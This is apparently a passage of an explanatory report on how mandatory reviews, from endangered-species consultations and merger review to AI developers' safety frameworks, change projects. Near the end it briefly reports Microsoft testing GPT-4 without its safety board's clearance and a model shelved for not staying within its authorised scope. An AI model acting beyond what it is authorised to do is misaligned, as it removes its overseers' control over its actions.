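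In theory the agency may disregard a biological opinion, but it rarely does when the service predicts jeopardy (Owen 2013, *Critical Habitat and the Challenge of Regulating Small Harms*). The Act itself forbids federal agencies to jeopardise a protected species, so an agency that ignores the opinion risks a lawsuit in which the government's own experts support the other side. An agency that completes the consultation and follows the opinion's conditions can also get permission for incidental harm that its project causes to endangered animals, which would normally be illegal.

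In *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), a challenge to one of these opinions, the US Supreme Court recognised that the opinion was formally advice from one agency to another but that its legal effect was almost decisive. Section 7 is therefore much closer to a veto than its wording suggests.

### What do so few objections prove?

The services almost never object outright. *Data contradict common perceptions about a controversial provision of the US Endangered Species Act* (Malcom and Li, 2015) examined how the Fish and Wildlife Service had used section 7. Between January 2008 and April 2015, the agency completed 81,461 informal consultations and 6,829 formal ones, and found jeopardy in only two. The median informal consultation took 13 days, and the median formal one took 62. These figures appear in Nossaman's *Widely Divergent Views of Section 7 Consultation Described in PNAS Articles*, a critical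 response from a law firm. Mongabay's *Researchers just proved that attacks on the Endangered Species Act are not based on reality* (2015) reported that none of the projects had to stop.

Other samples contain more objections, but still few. Owen had earlier collected more than 4,000 biological opinions from both services. *Novel data show expert wildlife agencies are important to endangered species protection* (Evans, Malcom and Li, 2019) later analysed the Marine Fisheries Service's consultations from 2000 to 2017.

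| Study | Service | Formal consultations or opinions | Share finding jeopardy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malcom and Li | Fish and Wildlife | 6,829 | 0.03% |
| Owen | Fish and Wildlife | 1,085 | 7.2% |
| Owen | Marine Fisheries | 2,962 | 0.5% |
| Evans and colleagues | Marine Fisheries | 4,934 | 1.5% |

Malcom and Li worked for Defenders of Wildlife, a conservation group that used their results to argue that the Act does not harm the economy. Nossaman's lawyers accepted the counts but disputed that conclusion. They argued that a short consultation can still impose expensive conditions, and that the formal stage may start after most of the negotiating is over, because the Fish and Wildlife Service decides when it begins. The service doesn't collect data on what compliance costs.

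The alternatives can be expensive. High Country News cites abandoning a dam to save a small fish, the snail darter, and sending less irrigation water to California farmers to protect another, the Delta smelt. A few such cases could make other developers more cautious without adding much to the number of objections.

The count could also be low because the reviewers had stopped objecting. Li asked why the Fish and Wildlife Service had almost stopped finding that projects threatened a species. Owen's data give some reason to worry that reviewers had become less willing to object. The service found jeopardy in 8.5% of its opinions under President George W. Bush and in none under President Obama, and a change of president is unlikely to have made the projects harmless. But Owen had far fewer opinions from the Obama years. Utah also accounts for about three-quarters of the service's jeopardy findings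 in his sample, so the rate may depend heavily on local projects or on the habits of one office.

To find out whether consultation changed anything, Owen read 138 opinions closely. None found jeopardy, but 96% imposed measures to limit the harm, many designed to protect habitat. Biologists at the services also told him they routinely asked agencies to change their project descriptions, and that the written opinions did not show these changes. One said the Fish and Wildlife Service always preferred to get conservation "up front".

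This is much better evidence that projects changed than anything in the NEPA figures. The conditions are written down, and the biologists explained how other changes go unrecorded. Still, biologists have an interest in believing that their work matters, and without monitoring data Owen could not check whether the measures helped the animals.

The services also supply information. In the 2019 study, the Marine Fisheries Service agreed with 79% of the agencies' predictions about how a project would affect a species. When they disagreed, the agency had usually underestimated the harm. In 22 consultations, the agency expected no harm to a species, but the service thought the project would jeopardise it. Evans and colleagues assume that the service was right, which is reasonable because it is made up of specialists, but it may sometimes be wrong.

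Probably not much of the influence comes from delay. A design change that avoids formal consultation saves about seven weeks at the median speeds, which may matter for a small dock but hardly for a dam. The risk of breaking the law and the offer of legal protection seem more important. However, both the delay and the legal risk encourage useful changes to the project, because the service can say which change would satisfy it, and a better-written file is not enough if it thinks the project will wipe out a species.

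Owen's study also suggests that extra legal powers may add little once a reviewer has strong ones. When the government designates an area as critical habitat, federal agencies may not damage it, even if the species would survive. Many of the biologists thought this rule gave them more leverage in negotiations. But Owen found no sign in the opinions that the services treated these areas differently, and they never objected to habitat damage unless they also found that the action would jeopardize the species.

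### A weaker threat from the courts

On 29 May 2025, the Supreme Court made NEPA lawsuits much harder to win. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, a case about a planned oil railway in Utah, the Court ruled 8–0 that judges owe agencies "substantial" deference when they review environmental studies. It also held that an agency need not study the effects of other projects that are separate in time or place, or outside its control (Kranz and Perls, 2025, *The Future of NEPA and Federal Permitting After Eagle County*).

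The ruling is a useful test of whether the fear of losing in court led to safer designs under NEPA. If it did, agencies should now demand less from developers, and projects should do more harm. If the fear mainly made studies longer, the studies should get shorter while the projects stay much the same.

So far the effect is visible mainly in the courts. Agencies won 11 of the 12 appeals that Danko and colleagues counted after the ruling in 2025, compared with 11 of 19 earlier that year. These numbers are small, and the contrast exaggerates the change because agencies had won about 80% of appeals in the previous decade. But the trend continued in 2026, and agencies had won every federal appeal that year by the time of a conference presentation from the International Association for Impact Assessment (IAIA, 2026).

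By March 2026, lower courts had cancelled only three agency actions since the ruling, but this did not appear to have slowed opponents' lawsuits, according to Bloomberg Government's *Environmentalists Push Reluctant Courts to Probe Permit Reviews* (2026). The conference presentation described the number of new appeals in 2026 as low, which is compatible with Bloomberg's account because most cases start in the lower courts and take time to reach an appeal.

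If opponents keep suing when they expect to lose, that would support the critics' view that opponents value the delay itself. It is too early to conclude this, because some of the lawsuits concern studies that agencies wrote under the old rules, and opponents may have filed others to find out how far the new deference goes.

There is little evidence yet about the projects themselves. A contributor to the American College of Environmental Lawyers predicted fewer full environmental impact statements and much less to fight over in court. Even if reviews get shorter, the ruling will not be the only possible reason. They were already speeding up before 2025, the two-year deadline was in force, and the government had withdrawn the Council on Environmental Quality's detailed NEPA regulations. A good test would compare the protective measures in similar projects before and after the ruling, especially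 at agencies that used to lose often.

The results will take years to arrive. Latham & Watkins' *One Year After Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2026) explains that agencies must first complete reviews under the new rules, and opponents must then challenge those reviews. At the median speed of 2024, an agency that began a full statement on the day of the ruling would finish it in the summer of 2027. If the court case then took the average time in the Breakthrough Institute's sample, the appeal would end in late 2031.

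## What do merger, rule-making, drug and weapons reviews show?

Environmental reviews combine delay, expert advice and the risk of a lawsuit, so it is hard to tell which of the three changes a project. Four other American reviews combine them differently. Merger officials have a fixed waiting period and can sue. White House officials who review draft regulations can hold them for months or years. The outside experts who advise on new drugs have almost no control over timing. The Pentagon's weapons tester must report to Congress before full production starts, but cannot stop it. The comparison is rough, because the four reviews also differ in who carries them out and what is at stake.

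### Mergers: a waiting period backed by a lawsuit

The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 requires companies planning a large merger to notify both the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department, and usually to wait 30 days before closing. During the wait, the investigating agency can issue a "Second Request" for more documents and data. The companies then cannot close the deal until they have substantially complied and, in most cases, another 30 days have passed. After that they can close if the agency takes no action, according to the FTC's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Annual Report for Fiscal Year 2025*. To stop a merger against the companies' will, the agency generally has to persuade a court.

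The agencies could sue before 1976. But companies often completed their mergers before officials could study them, and courts were reluctant to break up a merged company even when the merger had been illegal. The waiting period gave officials time to use the power they already had. The FTC believes this has significantly improved the agencies' ability to protect consumers. The FTC is judging its own work, but its claim is plausible because companies can drop a merger far more easily before they have combined their staff and factories.

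Most mergers face only the short first wait. In the 2025 fiscal year, which ended in September, companies reported 2,006 deals, and the agencies issued Second Requests for 41 of them, about 2.1% of those eligible. The agencies can also end the first wait early for a harmless deal. They resumed this practice in February 2025 and ended 265 waits early in the rest of the fiscal year, according to *Latest Annual HSR Report Highlights Continuity and Divergence Under Second Trump Administration* (Ciani-Dausch, Belin and Hart, 2026).

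The two waiting periods add up to 60 days, but significant merger investigations take much longer. They lasted an average of 12.3 months in 2025, according to the law firm Dechert's *DAMITT Q1 2026* (2026). The average fell to 10.1 months in the first nine months of 2026, according to *DAMITT Q3 2026* (2026). *DAMITT Q2 2026* (2026) advised companies to allow about ten months for the investigation, and another six to twelve if they wanted to be able to fight the agency in court.

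Much of the extra time comes from the Second Request, because the second 30-day waiting period starts only when the companies have complied. Officials can lengthen the wait by asking for more information, and companies can shorten it by answering quickly.

Companies may also agree to wait longer than the law requires. In July 2026 the Justice Department published a model agreement under which it first examines a small set of important documents. Within 35 days of receiving them all, it says whether it will close the case, narrow its request or demand everything. If it demands everything, the companies must wait 60 days after complying, instead of 30. They also promise not to complete the deal until ten days after a court has ruled in their favour. *DOJ's New "expedited Consideration" Merger Review Framework*, published by Mondaq, warns that companies could lose both time and leverage. Some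 may accept anyway because they want a quick answer that only the reviewer can give.

When the agencies object, most companies drop or change the deal without fighting in court. The table below combines the 2025 report with the FTC's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Annual Report for Fiscal Year 2024*. The 2024 column leaves out two settlements that did not last.

| | Fiscal year 2024 | Fiscal year 2025 |
|---|---|---|
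| Second Requests | 59 | 41 |
| Enforcement actions | 32 | 18 |
| Companies abandoned or restructured the deal before a lawsuit | 26 | 8 |
| Agency and companies settled at the outset | 0 | 5 |
| Agency sued | 6 | 5 |

A lawsuit can change a merger even if the agency loses. In March 2025 the FTC sued to stop the investment firm GTCR from buying Surmodics, which makes coatings for medical devices. The court ruled against the FTC, but the lawsuit had already prompted the companies to sell part of a competing coatings business, which the FTC could not have ordered them to do. They may have wanted to improve their chances in court or to end the dispute sooner.

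The agencies choose which abandoned deals to count as their successes, and some of those deals had other problems. The FTC's 2024 report mentions UnitedHealth's plan to buy the physician group Stewardship Health, which UnitedHealth dropped in July 2024 after the Justice Department looked into it. But Stewardship's parent company had filed for bankruptcy two months earlier. Adobe gave up its $20 billion purchase of the design company Figma after 15 months, although the Justice Department had not sued, but competition authorities outside the US had objected too.

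The agencies' announcements also leave out most of the investigations that changed nothing. The agencies had issued press releases about the outcomes of only 14 of the 41 Second Requests from fiscal year 2025, according to *Transparency In Merger Enforcement* (2026) by Akin, another law firm. Akin therefore also used companies' own disclosures, and found 16 investigations that ended in the first half of 2026. Seven ended in a settlement, two ended in an abandoned deal, and the agencies closed the other seven without taking action. Almost half of the companies thus went through a long investigation with no announced change to their deal.

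The agencies' willingness to bargain depends on who runs them. They reached seven settlements in fiscal year 2025, including two that ended lawsuits, compared with two the year before. Congress had not changed the waiting periods or the power to sue, but the new administration was more willing to accept a partial fix. In the first nine months of 2026, none of the 13 significant investigations that Dechert counted led to a lawsuit. The threat of a lawsuit may have been enough, or the agencies may have become easier to satisfy.

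Ciani-Dausch and colleagues now tell companies to consider possible remedies early in the deal process. Lawyers presumably recommend making changes in advance because they expect them to help, but the advice isn't evidence of how many companies follow it. Concessions may provide less certainty than before. After the Justice Department cleared Paramount's merger with Warner Bros. Discovery in 2026, a group of states sued to block it.

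### Draft regulations: a deadline that officials can extend

The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the White House budget office, reviews important draft regulations before federal agencies issue them. These include rules expected to cost the economy $100 million or more a year. Executive Order 12866, which President Clinton signed in 1993, gives the office 90 days to review each draft.

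Experts describe the limit on extensions differently. The Regulatory Review's *ACUS Examines Time it Takes the White House to Review Rules* (2013) interpreted the order as allowing one extension of up to 30 days, for a total of 120 days. George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center says that the head of the agency that wrote the regulation can request more time or the budget director can approve it. On that reading, the review has no clear maximum length.

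OIRA can also return a draft to the agency with a letter explaining what to reconsider. If the two sides cannot agree, the President decides, or the Vice President on his behalf.

Under the order, an agency may publish its regulation if the time runs out and OIRA has not returned it, but this is difficult in practice because the President can dismiss most of the officials who run these agencies. An agency head who published a rule while the White House was still reviewing it would be defying the President, and could hardly refuse to request an extension if the White House wanted more time. Agencies therefore keep waiting by default when the time runs out.

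OIRA reviews averaged 51 days from 1994 to 2011, well within the 90-day limit, but then became much longer, and many exceeded the limit, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Timeliness of OIRA Reviews*. The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, commissioned a study of the problem, Copeland's *Length of Rule Reviews by the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs* (2013). According to Shaffer's *Maybe not surprising, but still upsetting* (2013), a post for the advocacy group Environmental Defense Fund, the study linked the delays to election-year politics.

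One proposed regulation would have limited workers' exposure to silica, a dust that scars the lungs. OIRA held it for more than two and a half years, about ten times the 90-day limit, according to the Center for Progressive Reform's *ACUS's final statement on OIRA Is weak tea*. The Center, which campaigns for stronger regulation, complained that ACUS had responded too gently to such delays.

If officials hold a regulation back until after an election, the agency cannot shorten the delay by improving the rule, so it might drop the rule or submit it at a better time. But if OIRA's staff think the agency has underestimated a rule's costs, the agency has an incentive to correct the estimate or choose a cheaper rule, because either can speed up the review. Average review times do not separate these two kinds of delay.

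An agency also loses no sales while it waits. A late safety rule mostly harms the people it would have protected, so the agency may have little reason to make concessions until the President's term is nearly over. Delay then becomes much riskier for the agency, because a new administration can abandon the rule. A reviewer who can hold a rule past the end of the term therefore has something close to a veto.

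OIRA's effect on what regulations require is harder to show. The office completed 450 reviews in 2025, according to Ballotpedia's *Completed OIRA review of federal administrative agency rules*, and federal records show whether a draft changed during the review. But a draft can count as changed whether OIRA corrected a sentence or weakened a safety limit, and sometimes the agency itself wanted the change. Return letters, like presidential vetoes, are a poor measure of influence because an agency that learns informally that OIRA will reject its draft can withdraw it before OIRA sends the letter.

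Better evidence may come from independent agencies, such as the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which did not have to send their regulations to OIRA until President Trump ordered them to in February 2025. That May, OIRA completed its first review of an FCC regulation since 1982. Researchers could compare what these agencies proposed before and after the order, but would have to account for the new leadership that arrived at about the same time.

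### New drugs: expert votes without control over timing

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can refuse to let a company sell a new drug. Before it decides, it may ask a committee of outside experts to discuss the evidence in public and vote. The FDA does not have to follow the vote. Because consulting a committee is also optional, the experts cannot delay a drug by declining to finish their work.

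Researchers from New York University and Yale studied 376 FDA advisory committee meetings held between 2008 and 2015 and found that the FDA's final decision went against the committee 22% of the time, according to RAPS's *When FDA and Advisory Committees Disagree*. In three-quarters of those cases, the FDA was stricter than a committee that had been favourable, and in the rest, roughly 21 meetings, it was more lenient than its advisers.

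An agreement rate of 78% is weaker evidence of influence than it may seem, because some agreement would occur by chance. Suppose the committees favoured 75% of applications and the FDA independently approved 70%. They would both say yes 52.5% of the time and both say no 7.5% of the time, so they would agree on 60% of applications even if neither paid attention to the other or to the evidence.

The FDA and its expert advisers look at much the same trial results, so if a drug clearly works, the experts will probably recommend it and the FDA will probably approve it, even if the vote has no influence. The FDA was less likely to overrule a unanimous committee, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA goes against AdComm votes 22% of the time, study finds*. A unanimous vote may be harder to ignore, or it may just reflect clear evidence.

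The FDA has since followed its committees more often. Of the products that committees voted against from 2017 to 2022, the FDA approved only six, according to a study by the consultancy 3D Communications reported in Citeline's *Advisory Committee Disagreement With US FDA On Approval Decisions*. In 2021, the FDA approved the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm against its advisers' recommendation, which caused an outcry, partly because the public knew how the experts had voted.

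Publicity of this kind can make advice risky to ignore even when the advisers have no other power. It may also help explain why, when the FDA disagrees with its committees, it is more often stricter than more lenient. The FDA can defend rejecting a drug its advisers liked by saying it was being careful, but if it approves one they rejected and patients are harmed, critics will use the vote against it. But the pattern could also mean that the FDA has higher standards than its advisers.

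The FDA can avoid disagreeing with an advisory committee by not consulting one. RAPS's *FDA's use of adcomms prior to drug approval* reported that the agency referred a shrinking share of the drugs it approved to committees over about a decade, and that researchers questioned whether it had stable and transparent criteria for choosing which drugs to refer. The rise in agreement may therefore reflect which drugs still go to a committee rather than greater respect for the experts.

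A better test would start with what FDA staff thought before the meeting. If they were leaning towards approval but the FDA refused the drug after the committee voted no, the vote probably mattered. If the staff already had serious doubts, the committee may only have confirmed them.

### Weapons: a required report from a shrinking office

The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees tests of whether major weapons work in realistic combat conditions. The armed services can build a new weapon in small numbers while testing continues. Before full production begins, the Director must report to Congress on whether the tests were adequate and whether the weapon is effective. The Pentagon can then start full production even if the report is highly critical.

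The Director relies mainly on Congress, which can refuse to pay for the weapon and has historically used the office's reports when deciding what to fund. The office has also published an annual report on major programmes, so voters and journalists could see which weapons had failed their tests.

In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to eliminate "any non-statutory or redundant functions" and carry out its core legal duties with 30 civilian staff. The order, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), presented the cuts as a way to get weapons to soldiers faster. Hegseth also replaced the acting director and told the new director to keep fulfilling those duties, according to Military Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon's testing office in half, appoints new leader* (2025). The office therefore kept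 its legal duties but lost most of the staff who carried them out.

In *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, listed 89 authorised civilian positions before the order, 30 just after it and 45 by January 2026. Other counts start from a different baseline and put the initial cut at between about half and about three-quarters of the staff.

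The Pentagon also ended all the work that the Institute for Defense Analyses, a government-funded research centre, was doing for the office, according to CBS News' *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank after Hegseth slashes weapons-testing office*.

The number of programmes on the office's oversight list fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. The GAO found that several factors contributed, so the staff cuts may explain only part of the fall. It acknowledged that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes, but also found that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes.

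The gap is widest for weapons that the services develop on a fast track. In February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 such programmes, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The office's staff warned that the services could use the fast track to avoid legally required tests. The warning does not show that a defective weapon has been fielded as a result.

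In theory, a shortage of testers could give the office more power to delay full production, which cannot begin until the office delivers its report. But an overworked office can finish on time by looking less closely, and its report puts little pressure on programmes it does not oversee. The GAO suggested that Congress consider whether the law should explicitly require oversight of fast-track programmes, and whether the Director has enough authority over staffing.

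By August 2026 the office had removed the reports from its public website, and readers needed a Defense Department identity card to see them, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). The law requires the office to publish its annual reports. An official said that foreign adversaries could use AI tools to piece together the weaknesses of American weapons from the reports, which is a reasonable concern. But two members of Congress objected that publication helps make sure the Pentagon fixes serious defects. Congress can still act on what the office tells it, but it will face less outside pressure to do so.

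The office's influence on weapons before the cuts is hard to establish. Engineers may fix a defect after a report describes it, but they may have already found it themselves and planned the repair. The GAO studied staffing and oversight, and did not measure how often test reports led to better weapons. If the office did have influence, the programmes it dropped from its list should gradually show more defects after entering service than similar programmes it kept.

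The table below compares the four reviews.

| Review | Clock | Backstop power | Publicity | Observed effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mergers | Usually 30 days, plus 30 more after a Second Request; about ten months in practice for serious cases | Agencies can sue to block the deal | Lawsuits and settlements are public, but many investigations end without an announcement | Companies abandoned or restructured 26 of the 32 deals that agencies acted against in fiscal year 2024 |
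| Draft regulations | 90 days on paper, with extensions | The President settles disputes and can dismiss most agency heads | Records show when reviews end, but reveal little about who wanted a change | Some very long delays; effect on the content of rules unclear |
| New drugs | None that the committee controls | The FDA can refuse the drug | Committees discuss and vote in public | FDA decisions matched 78% of votes in 2008–2015, partly because both sides saw the same evidence |
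| Weapons | Full production waits for the Director's report | Congress can withhold money | Annual public reports, until the office took them offline in 2026 | Little direct evidence of changed weapons; the oversight list shrank by about a third in 2025 |

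## How do required reviews change projects inside companies and universities?

Government reviewers get their authority from laws and presidential orders, which the companies they review cannot change. Reviewers inside a company or university belong to the same organisation as the people whose projects they review, and its leaders can rewrite the rules if reviews become too slow or awkward.

### Waiting for sign-offs

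Large technology companies often require several departments to sign off on a new feature before launch. At Google Search, the last sign-off came from a "quality approver". A former approver described the process in Industrial Empathy's *Organizations are distributed systems*.

The quality approver received a request only after everyone else, including the legal, privacy and security reviewers, had agreed to the launch. The requests went out by email, and the team behind the feature could do little to speed up approval except nag. The quality approver tried to answer within 30 minutes. Some colleagues took a week or two and then replied with questions, because they were busy and had no direct stake in the product. A total of two to four weeks was not unusual.

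Any of these reviewers could stop a launch by refusing to approve it, so they had more power than advisers. But most of the waiting had little to do with risk. Harmless features waited in the same queue as dangerous ones, so a team could not save much time by making its feature safer.

Running reviews at the same time also shortens the delay. Four one-week reviews hold up a launch for four weeks if they are done one after another, but for only one week if they all start on the same day, and each reviewer has as much time to find problems either way.

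Some of Google's fastest teams worked on their next task while waiting for approval. A team that can do this loses less from each week of delay, so it has less reason to change a design to please a reviewer.

At Vercel, the former approver preferred a system in which launches don't need explicit approval. Each product area publishes a weekly summary of its plans, and a launch goes ahead unless a legal, privacy or security expert objects. A busy reviewer no longer holds up harmless launches, but may miss a risky one, especially if the product team's summary makes it sound routine. The post is one manager's recollection and gives no figures on how many problems either system catches.

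### How Meta curbed its privacy reviewers

Meta gave its internal reviewers much more power after a scandal and took much of it back a few years later. The FTC has overseen the company's handling of personal data since 2012, and that oversight made privacy reviews of its products compulsory, according to NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks* (2025). Meta greatly expanded its privacy work after a second settlement with the FTC in 2019. Michel Protti, its chief privacy officer for products, said the company realised that summer that it had to invest far more. According to Meta's *Privacy Progress Update*, the company has since spent more than $8 billion on privacy and has over 3,000 people working mainly on it.

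Reviewers considered whether a new feature for Facebook, Instagram or WhatsApp might violate users' privacy, harm children or spread misleading content. People carried out almost all of these reviews.

In February 2025, Kalley Huang reported for The Information that Meta was reducing its privacy teams' authority to delay launches. An internal post gave product teams the final say over which privacy risks to accept and whether to release a product. Executives said the reviews had slowed launches. Meta also planned to re-examine earlier privacy decisions because some practices had become "risk-averse", according to TipRanks' *Meta curbing privacy teams' clout over product releases, Information reports*.

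Meta then automated much of the review. Protti wrote to staff in March about "empowering product teams", and the company introduced the new process in April and May. According to internal documents obtained by NPR, software would soon handle up to 90% of all risk assessments. An AI system would decide immediately whether a project could go ahead, eMarketer reported. People could still check high-risk cases, but not by default. A former Meta executive told NPR that products would launch faster and with less scrutiny.

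Meta disputed this account, telling NPR that it was automating only "low-risk decisions". IAPP's *Meta's risk assessment updates look toward holistic approach* reports that Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, complained of "unfortunate mischaracterizations" and said that AI was not making risk decisions. Both sides may be describing the same system if people write the rules and software applies them to each project.

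In October 2025, Meta cut more than 100 jobs from its risk team. Most of those laid off had reviewed projects for privacy and similar risks, according to insiders cited in The Week's *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push* (2025). Protti told staff that the automated process gave "more accurate and reliable compliance outcomes" than manual reviews. Meta has an interest in saying so, and outsiders cannot check the claim without comparing human and automated decisions on similar projects.

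Within nine months, the reviewers had lost much of their power to delay launches, much of their routine work and some of their colleagues. Like the Pentagon's weapons-testing office, they still had a duty to review but less power to carry it out.

The executives' complaint about slow launches supports the view that costly delays can lead an organisation to weaken its reviewers. A company with many products has an especially strong reason to do so. Suppose it launches 200 features a year, and each loses $1 million while it waits for review. Redesigning one feature to get through faster saves at most $1 million, whereas halving every wait saves $100 million a year. Meta may also have had other reasons. Software had become better at routine checks, and several years had passed since the privacy breaches that led to the reviews.

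According to heise online's *Internal documents*, Meta did not apply the automation plan in the European Union, where legal requirements are stricter. The same executives wanted to launch quickly there too, so the exception suggests that a binding law can protect internal reviewers from their employer.

### Research money that waits for a review

Universities can delay researchers by withholding their funding. Stanford University began doing this in 2020 with its Ethics and Society Review, which *ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) describes and evaluates. Ordinary university ethics boards protect the people who take part in experiments, and under American rules they should not consider the long-range effects of applying the results. Many AI projects that could harm society therefore need no ethics approval.

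The Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) was the first to require the new review for its grants. Applicants write a short statement about their project's risks to society and how they plan to reduce them. HAI chooses the proposals it wants to fund and sends them to a panel of academics from fields such as computer science, philosophy and medicine. At least two panel members read each proposal, rate their concern from 1 to 5 and send comments to the researchers. If the panel is worried, the researchers must respond before HAI releases the money. The panel can recommend against funding a project, but HAI makes the final decision.

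In the first year, the panel reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for small ones. It asked the applicants for all six large grants and ten of the small ones to respond to its concerns, and eventually supported all 41 proposals.

One large project planned to build AI tutors. The panel worried that schools might use them to replace teachers, and that the software might focus on the students who were easiest to retain. The researchers promised to design the system for classrooms with a teacher present, and to test how well it worked for different groups of students.

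The panel got less from a project on measuring stress at work. Employers might use the technology to monitor their staff, so the panel asked for specific design features to prevent this. The researchers explained how they would protect the data, but not what would happen once companies sold the technology. The panel eventually accepted their promise to explain the importance of the privacy features in all their papers.

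Bernstein and colleagues surveyed the lead researchers on the 35 small projects, and 23 projects responded. Of the respondents, 58% felt that the review had influenced the design of their research, rising to 67% among those whom the panel had asked to respond to its concerns. The margin of error is large because the sample is small. The abstract of *Ethics and society review* gives a 95% confidence interval of 37% to 77% for the 58% figure.

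The interviews suggest that fewer projects had changed in a specific way. Only four of the 16 researchers interviewed could name a concrete change, although one had changed the project's main research question to focus on privacy. Six others were at an early stage and expected the review to affect their work later. Five saw no effect on their design. The last researcher thought the review could have changed the project, but the panel's concerns were about data the team had already collected.

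All of these figures come from researchers' self-reports. Bernstein and colleagues did not measure attitudes before the review, so they could not tell which changes the researchers would have made anyway. A few participants had applied partly because they liked the idea of an ethics review. People who did not answer the survey may also have thought less of the review. If none of them felt any influence, the 58% would fall to just under 40%.

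The delay probably had little effect, because the panel's exchange with researchers takes only one to two weeks, according to Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review*. The panel mostly supplied information. In 26 of the 35 small projects, it raised risks that the researchers had not mentioned. Some researchers also thought harder before submitting. One engineer's team spent two hours imagining bad uses of its technology because, the engineer said, "We don't want to be embarrassed by not having thought about obvious downstream harms."

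Holding back the money still mattered because it made everyone take part. Among the researchers who did not have to respond to the panel, 37% said they would go through the review again only if it were required. A voluntary review would probably have missed many of them.

The review has lasted, perhaps because it takes researchers so little time. Everyone who answered the survey was willing to go through the review again, but nearly all the interviewees said they would not have time for a more demanding process. By November 2024, the panel had reviewed over 160 proposals for AI research worth more than $67 million, according to a letter from Stanford HAI (2024) to the National Science Foundation. The letter lists the most common risks, such as bias, which arose in 80% of HAI projects, but has no new figures on how many designs changed.

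AI conferences also review the ethics of research, but only after it is finished. In 2021 NeurIPS, one of the largest, accepted several papers on condition that they address ethical problems, and rejected one on ethical grounds. Earlier studies did not consider whether these reviews shape research, according to *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (2026).

### Who can object at an AI developer?

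The largest AI developers publish safety frameworks, company policies for managing the most serious risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria, many of them based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The table shows who advises and who decides at four of these companies under the frameworks in force in 2025. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026.

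| Developer | Who advises | Who decides | Who else can step in |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The Safety Advisory Group | The company's leadership | The board can reverse a decision |
| Anthropic | Staff and outside experts, but no standing committee | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, receive the reports |
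| Google DeepMind | Unnamed "corporate governance bodies" | Not clear | Not clear |
| Amazon | The team that tests the model | Presumably the senior leaders who receive its report | Not clear |

OpenAI's leadership can overrule the Safety Advisory Group or decide without it, so a negative opinion from the group does not automatically delay a release. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has more formal power, because the officer approves decisions to deploy a model and could presumably stop a release by refusing. But Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether the officer is meant to challenge the decision-makers or is one of them.

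At Amazon, the testing team must report any result above the company's danger threshold to the chief security officer, the company's lawyers and the head of the team that developed the model.

The frameworks' clearest promises to stop work are triggered by a model's capabilities, not by a reviewer's objection. For example, OpenAI promises to "halt further development" when a model reaches the company's most dangerous level of capability. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has some indirect influence because it assesses which level a model has reached. Four companies scored 50% for such promises, and most of the others scored 25% or less. Many companies say only that they "may consider" a step such as pausing development.

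Few of the frameworks give anyone the job of challenging management. Seven of the 12 companies scored 10% or less on this criterion, and OpenAI's score of 50% was among the highest. Eight companies scored zero for having a senior executive in charge of risk, and seven scored zero for internal audits.

Staff whose advice is ignored may still be able to warn someone more powerful. In its framework, Anthropic promised employees a way to report breaches of the policy anonymously, with protection against retaliation. Complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer could go to members of the board. OpenAI had a whistleblower policy, but its framework included no promise of protection from retaliation.

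Stelling and colleagues warn that a framework may not reflect what a company does in practice. A company may have a vague document but listen carefully to its safety staff, or have an impressive committee and ignore it.

The law has started to make these documents more binding. In California, a large developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. A company that promised in writing to wait for its reviewers, and then released a model without them, might have to pay. But in the earlier invented example, a week of delay cost $20 million, so the fine alone would do little to deter a developer in a hurry. The rule also gives companies a reason to make vague promises.

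### A bypassed review

OpenAI and Microsoft set up a joint safety board to review AI systems before release. In 2022, Microsoft quietly tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India without the board's clearance, according to a New Yorker investigation summarised in Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*. OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test. The investigation drew on more than 100 interviews and internal documents.

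The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft about the risks of adding a chatbot based on the unreleased GPT-4 to Bing, and that Microsoft added it anyway (cited in Business Standard, *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI*).

The India test shows that a required review has no influence on a project that never reaches it. It is unclear why Microsoft skipped the board. The company may have wanted to avoid a delay, or the staff who ran the test may have thought a small trial did not need clearance. It is also unclear whether the board had begun to examine the model, what changes it would have requested, and whether anyone at Microsoft faced consequences for bypassing it.

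In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October, because the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do in internal tests. Reuters reported this in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), citing The Wall Street Journal.

The test results would give the company a reason to wait even if no reviewer objected. Outsiders would see the same postponed launch whether the Safety Advisory Group recommended the delay, the leadership decided on it as soon as it saw the results, or the leadership overruled the group's advice to go ahead.

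## How did US government review affect AI model releases in 2026?

In June 2026 the US government disrupted the release of two companies' most powerful AI models. It banned foreigners from using Anthropic's models and asked OpenAI to withhold its models from the public for a few weeks. Both interventions came within a month of an executive order that set up a voluntary review.

### The terms of Executive Order 14409

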